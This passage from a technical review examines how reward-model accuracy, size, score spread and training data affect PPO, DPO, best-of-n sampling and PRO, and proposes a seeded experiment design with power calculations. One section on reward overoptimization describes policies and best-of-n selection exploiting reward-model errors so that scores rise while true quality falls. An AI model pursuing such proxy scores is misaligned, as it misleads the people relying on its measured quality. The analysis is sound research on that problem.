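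The relationship was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, using 17 of their own reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. Results also plateaued in Liu and colleagues' PPO experiment, where the policies trained with the two most accurate reward models had equal human win rates.

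Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied the size of the reward model and its training data separately. They trained reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences, or on a larger mix that included HH-RLHF. The policy was Tülu 2 13B, which before PPO scored 46.0% on the GSM8K math problems and averaged 56.8 on their full set of tests.

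| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5% | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the lowest average after PPO. With UltraFeedback, the larger reward model raised the gain from best-of-n sampling by 4.5 points but raised the PPO average by only 0.6, and most of the PPO increase came from mathematics. With the mixed data, the larger size hardly helped even in mathematics. Switching the preference data had a larger effect. Tülu 2 averaged 58.1 after DPO on HH-RLHF and 61.0 after DPO on the best version of UltraFeedback.

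Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-n sampling and PPO using the same reward models. They made ten versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each version then served in turn as the true standard for the other nine. For each of the 90 combinations, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement survived when the policy used the imperfect reward model:

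$$\text{share kept} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average score under the true standard, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised with the true standard, and $\pi$ is the policy optimised with the imperfect reward model. If optimising with the true standard would have raised the score by 2 points and optimising with the imperfect reward model raised it by 1.5, the share kept is 75%. Wen and colleagues call the share lost, here 25%, policy regret.

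The correlation between accuracy and the share kept was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. With either method, reward models of nearly equal accuracy could lead to quite different results. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so these correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent data points.

Like best-of-n sampling, PRO uses a reward model to compare existing answers, so accuracy on those answers should matter more than it does in PPO. But PRO, like PPO, also has to change the policy, and a better choice of training answer helps only if the policy learns something from it that applies to new prompts. The plateau in PPO is therefore a reason to expect diminishing returns in PRO too, though the experiments do not show where they would begin.

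### Reward overoptimization

Reward scores can rise without a matching rise in real quality. Liu and colleagues linked this problem, usually called reward overoptimization, to Goodhart's law. It can affect best-of-n sampling as well as training.

Random error alone can explain part of the mismatch. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average, and one that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better. The score overstates quality by more as it increases, but expected quality still rises. Expected quality falls only if the errors are especially large among the highest-scoring answers, for example because those answers are unlike the reward model's training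 data.

Wen and colleagues derived how accuracy should relate to overoptimization if quality and error are both normally distributed. Their real reward models did not fit this relationship closely, since some with similar accuracy differed greatly in how much they overoptimized. Accuracy measures errors on ordinary pairs of answers, so it can miss the errors on unusually high-scoring answers that overoptimization depends on.

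Frick and colleagues observed the problem without fine-tuning a language model. They took up to 32 answers to each coding task, selected the one a reward model scored highest, and tested whether it worked. A larger set of answers was more likely to include a correct one, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model overrated. For many of the reward models, choosing from more answers eventually made the selected answer less likely to work.

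Ordinary PRO limits this danger because an extreme error in the reward model matters only if a candidate triggers it, and there are usually only two to five fixed candidates per prompt. The danger would grow if the policy added its own answers, as in self-bootstrapping, or if a developer had the reward model choose from dozens of candidates.

A policy trained on fixed answers can also keep getting better at ranking answers after its own answers start to get worse. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on HH-RLHF with DPO, which uses fixed answers, and with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning. As the DPO policy drifted further from its starting point, it kept getting better at ordering new preference pairs, but its win rate against the starting policy peaked and then declined. With reinforcement learning, the reward score and the win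 rate rose together throughout the range they tested. DPO had the higher win rate when both policies had drifted by the same small amount.

He and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to training on answers that differ more and more from what the policy writes. PRO also trains on fixed answers, so it could have the same problem, although its SFT loss may delay it by keeping the top answer likely. If a reward model with widely spread scores changes the policy faster, a comparison after two passes through the data could measure one policy near its best performance and the other after it has begun to decline.

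### Accurate reward models with nearly equal scores

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy writes each of three answers a third of the time, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Model A's score | Model B's score |
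|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

Model A orders all three pairs of answers correctly. Model B gets one pair wrong, putting answer 3 above answer 2. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push on an answer is its probability times its score minus the average score. The push towards answer 1 is 0.003 with model A and 0.13 with model B, which is 40 times as strong. Model B also wrongly pushes answer 2 down, but the average true quality still rises 20 times as fast at first as with model A.

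Razin and colleagues capture this with the reward variance, which is half the average squared score gap between two answers that the policy writes to the same prompt:

$$\text{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

They proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$. If the variance of the reward is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The result holds however accurate the reward model is.

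Multiplying model A's scores by 40 would remove its disadvantage in this example, and developers often rescale scores for this reason. Rescaling is less useful if a reward model clearly separates good answers from terrible ones but barely distinguishes among the answers the policy writes. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy can lead to slow training for another.

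Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B by reinforcement learning and treated the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. Five of their reward models were 59 to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers. They built a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, which made it perfectly accurate but gave it the lowest variance. They put all the reward models on a common scale before training. The perfectly accurate one improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate ones.

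Across these runs, true improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the policy slowly, and it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. When training continued longer, true quality levelled off sooner with the inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell.

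Only part of this applies to PRO. If a reward model's scores are nearly equal, PRO's temperatures make the ranking loss very weak. But the SFT loss still trains the policy on the top answer, which will be well chosen if the reward model is accurate. PRO would then behave much like best-of-n fine-tuning instead of stalling. The problem is also easier to detect in PRO, since the candidates are fixed and a developer can measure the gaps between their scores before training.

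### Matching the reward model to the policy and the prompts

The reward models that score best on a benchmark are not always suited to a given policy. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, the policy was the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B. Their best reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8 on their benchmark, while the best one built from the same Tülu model as the policy scored 68.2. But PPO gave much worse results with the reward models built from Llama Instruct. Tülu and Llama Instruct were both trained from the same base model, so even a fairly small difference between the reward model's starting point and the policy's seems to matter. Weakening the penalty on the policy's drift did not close the gap.

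Shared ancestry between the reward model and the policy is less likely to matter in PRO, because the reward model never has to score answers from the changing policy. Frick and colleagues' results fit this view. Skywork-Llama-8B comes from the same Llama 3.1 family as their policy and brought no improvement, while the unrelated InternLM2-7B raised the Arena score by 26 points. One comparison can't rule out an effect of ancestry, and the effect could reappear if the policy added its own answers to the rankings.

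A mismatch between the prompts and the reward model's training data is a bigger concern for PRO. Malik and colleagues' policies also got worse when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. When Ivison and colleagues used math problems from GSM8K's training set as prompts, their best 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's accuracy from 46% to 62%. Their 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback worked better with UltraFeedback prompts than with math problems, probably because it could not judge math answers well. In PRO, the reward model has to judge responses to whatever prompts are in the dataset, and its mistakes directly affect the ranking.

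The accuracy test should also reflect the preferences by which the policy will be judged. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good answers in which only one suits a particular user. Human annotators gave both kinds of answer average ratings of at least 4.3 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The preferred answers averaged about 4.9 for fit with the user's wishes, and the rejected ones about 1.5. No reward model got more than 76% of the pairs right in any of the three subject areas. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter one in all three, as it had in Frick and colleagues' experiment.

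Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on these pairs predicts the results of personalised best-of-n sampling and PPO better than earlier personal benchmarks do. They judged those results by the same kind of user-specific criteria that defined the pairs, so one would expect a close match. The same caution applies to PRO when GPT-4 supplies both the accuracy labels and the final verdicts.

### The experiments side by side

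| Experiment | Method | What varied | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaki and colleagues | RS-DPO, best-of-n fine-tuning, PPO | Training data of two 6.9B reward models | GPT-4 | The reward model with broader training data did better in 8 of 10 comparisons, mostly within the noise |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO on fixed answers | Nine reward models, 7B to 340B | 12,190 human votes | Accuracy was the best predictor; the largest reward model gave the lowest score |
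| Ivison and colleagues | PPO and best-of-n sampling | Size (13B or 70B) and training data | Mostly benchmarks | Large gains in best-of-n sampling, small ones in PPO outside mathematics |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO and best-of-n sampling | Share of flipped labels in ten reward models | Another of the ten reward models | Correlation with accuracy of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-n sampling | 113 reward models | Mostly benchmarks | Correlation of 0.87 with benchmark score |
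| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 reward models | Mostly benchmarks | Plateau among decent reward models; worse results with a different ancestry |
| Razin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy and reward variance | ArmoRM, a reward model | A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance was slower than less accurate ones |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO and best-of-n sampling | Reward models' fit with individual users | User-specific criteria | Personal accuracy predicted results better than earlier personal benchmarks |

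## A test that separates accuracy from size, score scale and judge

None of the experiments in the last table used PRO, so we can't tell from them how much a PRO policy gains from a more accurate reward model. A small laboratory could find out by training many small policies on the same candidate answers and changing only what ranks them. The plan below has 45 settings with five training runs each, or 225 runs. This is affordable, since about 240 runs in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), with policies of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, took about 235 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

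### The policy and the candidates

The policy should have 1 to 2 billion parameters, because the test needs many repeated runs more than it needs a strong model. In their work on data diversity, Song and colleagues had enough compute for three seeds with OPT-1.3B but only one with LLaMA-7B. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter policy for two passes over 24,000 prompts with two answers each takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, if a prompt and answer together average 300 tokens. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about ten minutes.

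Results from small policies, however, can fail to hold for larger ones. Li tested five methods on school mathematics at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and SimPO (a variant of DPO) came last at the smaller size and first at the larger. The ranking of reward models could also change with policy size, so the laboratory should repeat its two or three most important comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

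All settings with the same ranking length should use the same prompts and answers. At length 2, the answers are the original HH-RLHF pairs. At length 5, each prompt gets three more answers, all from one language model about as good as those that wrote the HH-RLHF answers. Nearly every reward model would put a much stronger model's answer first, which would make the effect of reward model accuracy hard to see.

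### What ranks the answers

| Source of the ranking | Versions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 1, at length 2 only | Reference point from the original data |
| Random order | 1 | Baseline for training on the candidates without any preference information |
| Longer answer wins | 1 | Errors that all point the same way |
| One strong labeller | 5, with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% of pairs wrong | A change in accuracy and nothing else |
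| Reward models of equal size | 3, with different accuracies | Realistic errors without a difference in size |
| Reward models of equal accuracy | 2 more, one smaller and one larger | A difference in size without a difference in accuracy |

The random order serves as a baseline because even badly labelled pairs can teach a base model to answer like an assistant, as Tao and Li's flipped labels did. Without it, a policy trained with a nearly useless reward model could look like a success. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used a similar control in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* when they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They ran reinforcement learning with both real and random rewards, and credited the real rewards only with improvements that the random ones did not produce.

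Always choosing the longer answer is right more often than chance on many datasets. If this rule is right on 60% of the training pairs, it is as accurate as the strong labeller with 40% of pairs wrong. Comparing policies trained on these two sets of labels would show whether errors that all favor longer answers do more harm than random ones.

The strong labeller is a large language model that ranks all the candidates. Its rankings won't match human preferences perfectly, but the laboratory can control exactly how many of them it corrupts. Flipping single pairs works for rankings of length 2, but at length 5 it can create contradictions, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. A better method is to pick a share $q$ of the prompts at random and shuffle their whole rankings. On average, half of the pairs in a shuffled ranking are wrong, so the overall error rate is $q/2$ at either length.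 For example, shuffling 40% of the rankings makes 20% of the pairs wrong. The best answer then stays on top for 80% of prompts at length 2, but only 68% at length 5.

### Matching the reward models

All five reward models should come from one family of language models and be trained on the strong labeller's choices, using prompts that PRO does not use. This keeps the source of the labels constant, unlike in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The Qwen2.5 family would work, since Wen and colleagues trained reward models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from it. Sizes of 0.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters would give a 28-fold range, slightly wider than the gap between Pythia-1.4B and Starling-34B.

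The laboratory trains three reward models with 3 billion parameters each, flipping a different number of training labels for each model. Wen and colleagues used label flipping in their main experiment. They also trained reward models on increasingly large shares of the same data, but accuracy then predicted best-of-n sampling results less well, possibly because the reward models were too similar.

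The other two reward models, with 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, should match the middle 3-billion-parameter model in accuracy. The target has to be the smallest model's accuracy, because flipping labels can make a larger model worse, but the smallest is hard to improve. With 24,000 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the laboratory can match them to within a point. The largest model will have learned from the noisiest labels, so the models will differ in label noise as well as size. Matching the largest model a second time, by stopping its training early instead of flipping labels, would help to check whether the noise matters.

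The laboratory should measure accuracy on the answers that PRO trains on. Wen and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome of best-of-n sampling on mathematics, while accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. At length 5, the laboratory should measure accuracy on all ten pairs for each prompt. Where human labels exist, it should also report accuracy against them, because two reward models that agree equally often with the labeller may not agree equally often with people.

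### Order, spread and ranking length

Each of the five reward models is used to train policies with three versions of PRO's loss. The first uses only the order of the answers and leaves out the temperatures. The second uses score gaps, after dividing each reward model's scores by its average gap so that the average gap is 1 for every model. The third uses the raw gaps. Labels and rules supply no scores, so the settings based on them use only the order. This gives 13 order-only settings at length 2, 12 at length 5, and 20 settings with gaps.

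The rescaling is necessary because flipping a reward model's training labels also narrows the gaps between its scores. Suppose the true preferences are clear-cut and 30% of the labels are flipped. A perfectly fitted reward model would assign any preference a probability of at most 70%, so its largest score gap between two responses would be $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. With 10% flipped, the largest gap would be 2.2. With raw gaps, a less accurate reward model would also give PRO a weaker ranking loss, and the laboratory couldn't tell whether the lower accuracy or the weaker loss had hurt the policy.

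Comparing the raw and rescaled versions of one reward model tests scale directly, because the two differ only by a constant multiplier. The order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. If a reward model's average gap is already close to 1, the laboratory can multiply its scores by five instead.

The training code should sort every ranking by reward score so that no gap between scores is negative. All versions should keep the SFT loss, because Song and colleagues got very poor policies when they removed both it and the temperatures. Comparisons between reward models are fair within each ranking length, but a difference between the two lengths could come from the SFT loss, which has a larger weight in longer rankings.

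### Only disagreements can matter through order

When PRO uses only the order, two reward models give a policy identical training on every pair that they order the same way. Any effect of accuracy has to come from the other pairs. If the reward models have accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ and make errors independently, the share of pairs they order differently is

$$d = p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$$

Pythia-1.4B and Starling-34B have accuracies of 59.4% and 80.2% on the mixed test set, so if their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 44% of pairs (0.118 + 0.326). The real share is probably lower, because some pairs are hard for both models. Counting the disagreements before training takes very little compute, and if two reward models disagree on only 5% of pairs, the laboratory can skip the training runs.

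Two reward models with equal accuracy can still train a policy differently, because they can misrank different pairs. If each is right on 70% of pairs and they err independently, they disagree on 42% of pairs, and each is right on half of those. If the larger reward model still produced a better policy when training used only the order of the answers, its mistakes would probably be less harmful, such as swapping two answers of nearly equal quality.

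Training only on the pairs that two reward models order differently makes a small effect easier to detect, because the two policies are then trained on opposite preferences for every pair. At a disagreement rate of 44%, the average contrast per pair is about 2.3 times as strong as in the full data. This would also exaggerate the practical benefit of the better reward model, so the method can test whether order matters but not estimate how much. For rankings of five answers, the most useful measure is how often the two reward models rank different answers first.

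### How many comparisons the judges need

If accuracy had no effect, the more accurate of two reward models would still produce the better policy half the time. The ranking by accuracy would exactly match the ranking by results once in 24 times with four reward models, as in Liu and colleagues' PPO experiment, and once in 120 times with the five versions of the strong labeller.

The size of the difference matters too. Suppose one policy truly wins a share $p$ of the comparisons that do not end in a tie. To have an 80% chance of telling this from an even match, at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory needs about

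$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win rate | Untied comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52.5% | 3,130 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

With 40 untied comparisons, a win rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Song and colleagues' human evaluation of PRO seems to have had about 35 such comparisons. AlpacaEval 2.0, a common test for chat models, has 805 prompts, just enough to detect a 55% win rate if ties are rare. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports standard errors of 1 to 2 points for its results on such tests.

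A test with human judges needs more comparisons because they declare more ties. At the 56% tie rate in Song and colleagues' evaluation, the laboratory would need about 1,780 human comparisons to get 780 untied ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models prompt by prompt instead of comparing their averages. This would make the results more precise, because both models tend to do badly on the same hard prompts. Sampling several answers to each prompt would also improve precision. In one example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

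Miller also warns against treating related questions as independent. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. HH-RLHF has a similar problem, since several prompts can come from the same conversation. For the same reason, if a judge compares a pair of answers in both orders, the two verdicts should count as one observation.

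### Variation between seeds

A random seed sets the order of the training examples and any other random choices in training, so two runs that differ only in seed produce different policies. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration with three seeds and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that they had interpreted. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per configuration, and confirming a 3.2-point effect about 40.

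Adding test prompts does not solve this problem. A lucky seed can improve a policy's answers to all kinds of prompts at once, so its advantage doesn't average out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows mathematically that the usual formulas assume random variation affects each question independently, which is true when a model samples its answers but not when the variation comes from training. Wang found that policies differing only in their training seed showed "significant" differences more often than expected by chance on one question-answering test, and less often on another.

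Bootstrapping, in which researchers repeatedly resample the test prompts to estimate an error bar, has the same limitation. It estimates how the result would change if the same two policies were tested on other prompts, but not how it would change with other policies trained from the same recipe, which is what the laboratory needs to know.

Suppose it trains $m$ pairs of policies, one from each of two reward models, and divides $N$ untied comparisons equally among the pairs, using different prompts for each. If the true win rate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the standard error of the average win rate in a close match is about

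$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{0.25}{N}}$$

If $\tau$ is 4 points, testing one pair of policies with 780 comparisons gives a standard error of 4.4 points. Making ten times as many comparisons of the same two policies only reduces it to 4.0 points. Training five pairs and splitting the original 780 comparisons among them reduces it to 2.5 points.

Published values for seed variation differ too much to use as a guide. Li found a standard deviation of 2.3 points over five DPO runs, but 0.6 over three runs in another part of the same project. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. Safety scores can vary more. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *Assessing the Macro and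 Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) found that seeds changed individual predictions as well as average scores.

The laboratory therefore has to measure seed variation in its own setup, ideally by training one setting ten times before starting the others. Even with ten runs, the true standard deviation could be 1.8 times the estimate. *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends averaging each run's score over its last few checkpoints before calculating the variation, to remove some of the short-term fluctuation within a run.

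Five seeds per setting are enough to detect fairly large effects. If $\tau$ is 4 points, five pairs of policies and 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a win rate about 7 points above 50%, provided the laboratory pools all its runs to estimate the seed variation. If it estimates the variation from those five pairs alone, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about 9 or 10 points. If the trial runs vary this much, the laboratory should add seeds to the most important comparisons.

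It should also check that different seeds produce different policies. Li found that a fault in how the training code passed seeds to its data sampler had made supposedly different runs identical. Error bars from such runs would be zero, which could easily be mistaken for excellent stability.

With 45 settings, some differences will look significant by chance. When Li compared 19 variants of DPO with the original, one scored 4.1 points higher, with a p-value of 0.013. That would count as significant in a single comparison, but 19 comparisons require a threshold of 0.0026. The laboratory should choose a few main comparisons before training and write down what result would count as a success. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for their reinforcement learning runs, and had to report that a 9.1-point improvement fell short of their target.

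### Choosing the judges

In this design, a more accurate reward model matches the strong labeller's preferences more closely, including any that people don't share. The main judges should therefore be at least two language models from developers unconnected with the labeller, the reward models or the policy. Each should judge every pair of answers in both orders. The laboratory can also have the labeller judge the same answers. If the labeller gives the more accurate reward model's policy a 65% win rate and the independent judges give it 56%, the 9-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the policy gained from matching the labeller's particular preferences.

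Human judges are too expensive to use in every setting, but they should compare the least and most accurate of the equal-sized reward models. At two minutes each, six times as long as Liu and colleagues allowed, 1,780 comparisons would take about 59 hours of work.

Every result also needs a version that controls for length, because length control can change a ranking. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), a policy trained with SelectiveDPO had a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary DPO. After length control, SelectiveDPO had 8.9% and DPO had 9.4%. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), raising $\beta$ in a variant of DPO at first improved the raw score, while the length-controlled score fell.

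A simple way to control for length is to fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdict from the difference in length between the two answers, then use it to predict the win rate for answers of equal length. The laboratory should also report the raw win rate.

### Possible outcomes

A finding of "no difference" is informative only if the margin of error is narrow. If two reward models' policies each win half of their comparisons, but the margin is 10 points either way, there could still be a useful effect. In the table, "no difference" means that the results rule out an effect of 5 points or more, which may take more than five seeds.

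| Result | Claim it would support | Claim it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Random order does as well as the unaltered strong labeller | The policy gains from the candidates themselves, not from their ranking | A more accurate ranking improves the policy |
| Policies get worse as the labeller's errors increase, and the equal-sized reward models finish in order of accuracy | Accuracy improves the policy | A reward model has to be larger to be better for PRO |
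| Policies get worse as the labeller's errors increase, but the equal-sized reward models do not finish in order of accuracy | It matters which pairs a reward model gets wrong | Accuracy is enough for choosing a reward model |
| With equal accuracy and order only, the larger reward model produces the better policy | Size has a benefit that accuracy does not measure | Size helps only by raising accuracy |
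| With equal accuracy and order only, there is no difference between sizes | Size helps through the ranking only by raising accuracy | Size has a separate benefit |
| One reward model produces different policies with raw and rescaled gaps | Score scale affects PRO | Comparisons with raw gaps measure the effect of accuracy alone |
| The longer-answer rule beats random order, but only before length control | The judges reward length | A higher raw win rate means better answers |
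| The labeller prefers the more accurate reward model's policy, but people and independent judges find no difference | The policy learned the labeller's taste | Higher accuracy on the labeller's choices gives better alignment by human standards |
| Accuracy makes a difference at length 2 but none at length 5 | The benefit depends on the candidates, the ranking length or the weight of the SFT loss | Accuracy matters equally throughout PRO |
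| No difference between settings exceeds the variation between seeds | Any effect is smaller than the experiment could detect | Accuracy, size or scale has a large effect in this setup |
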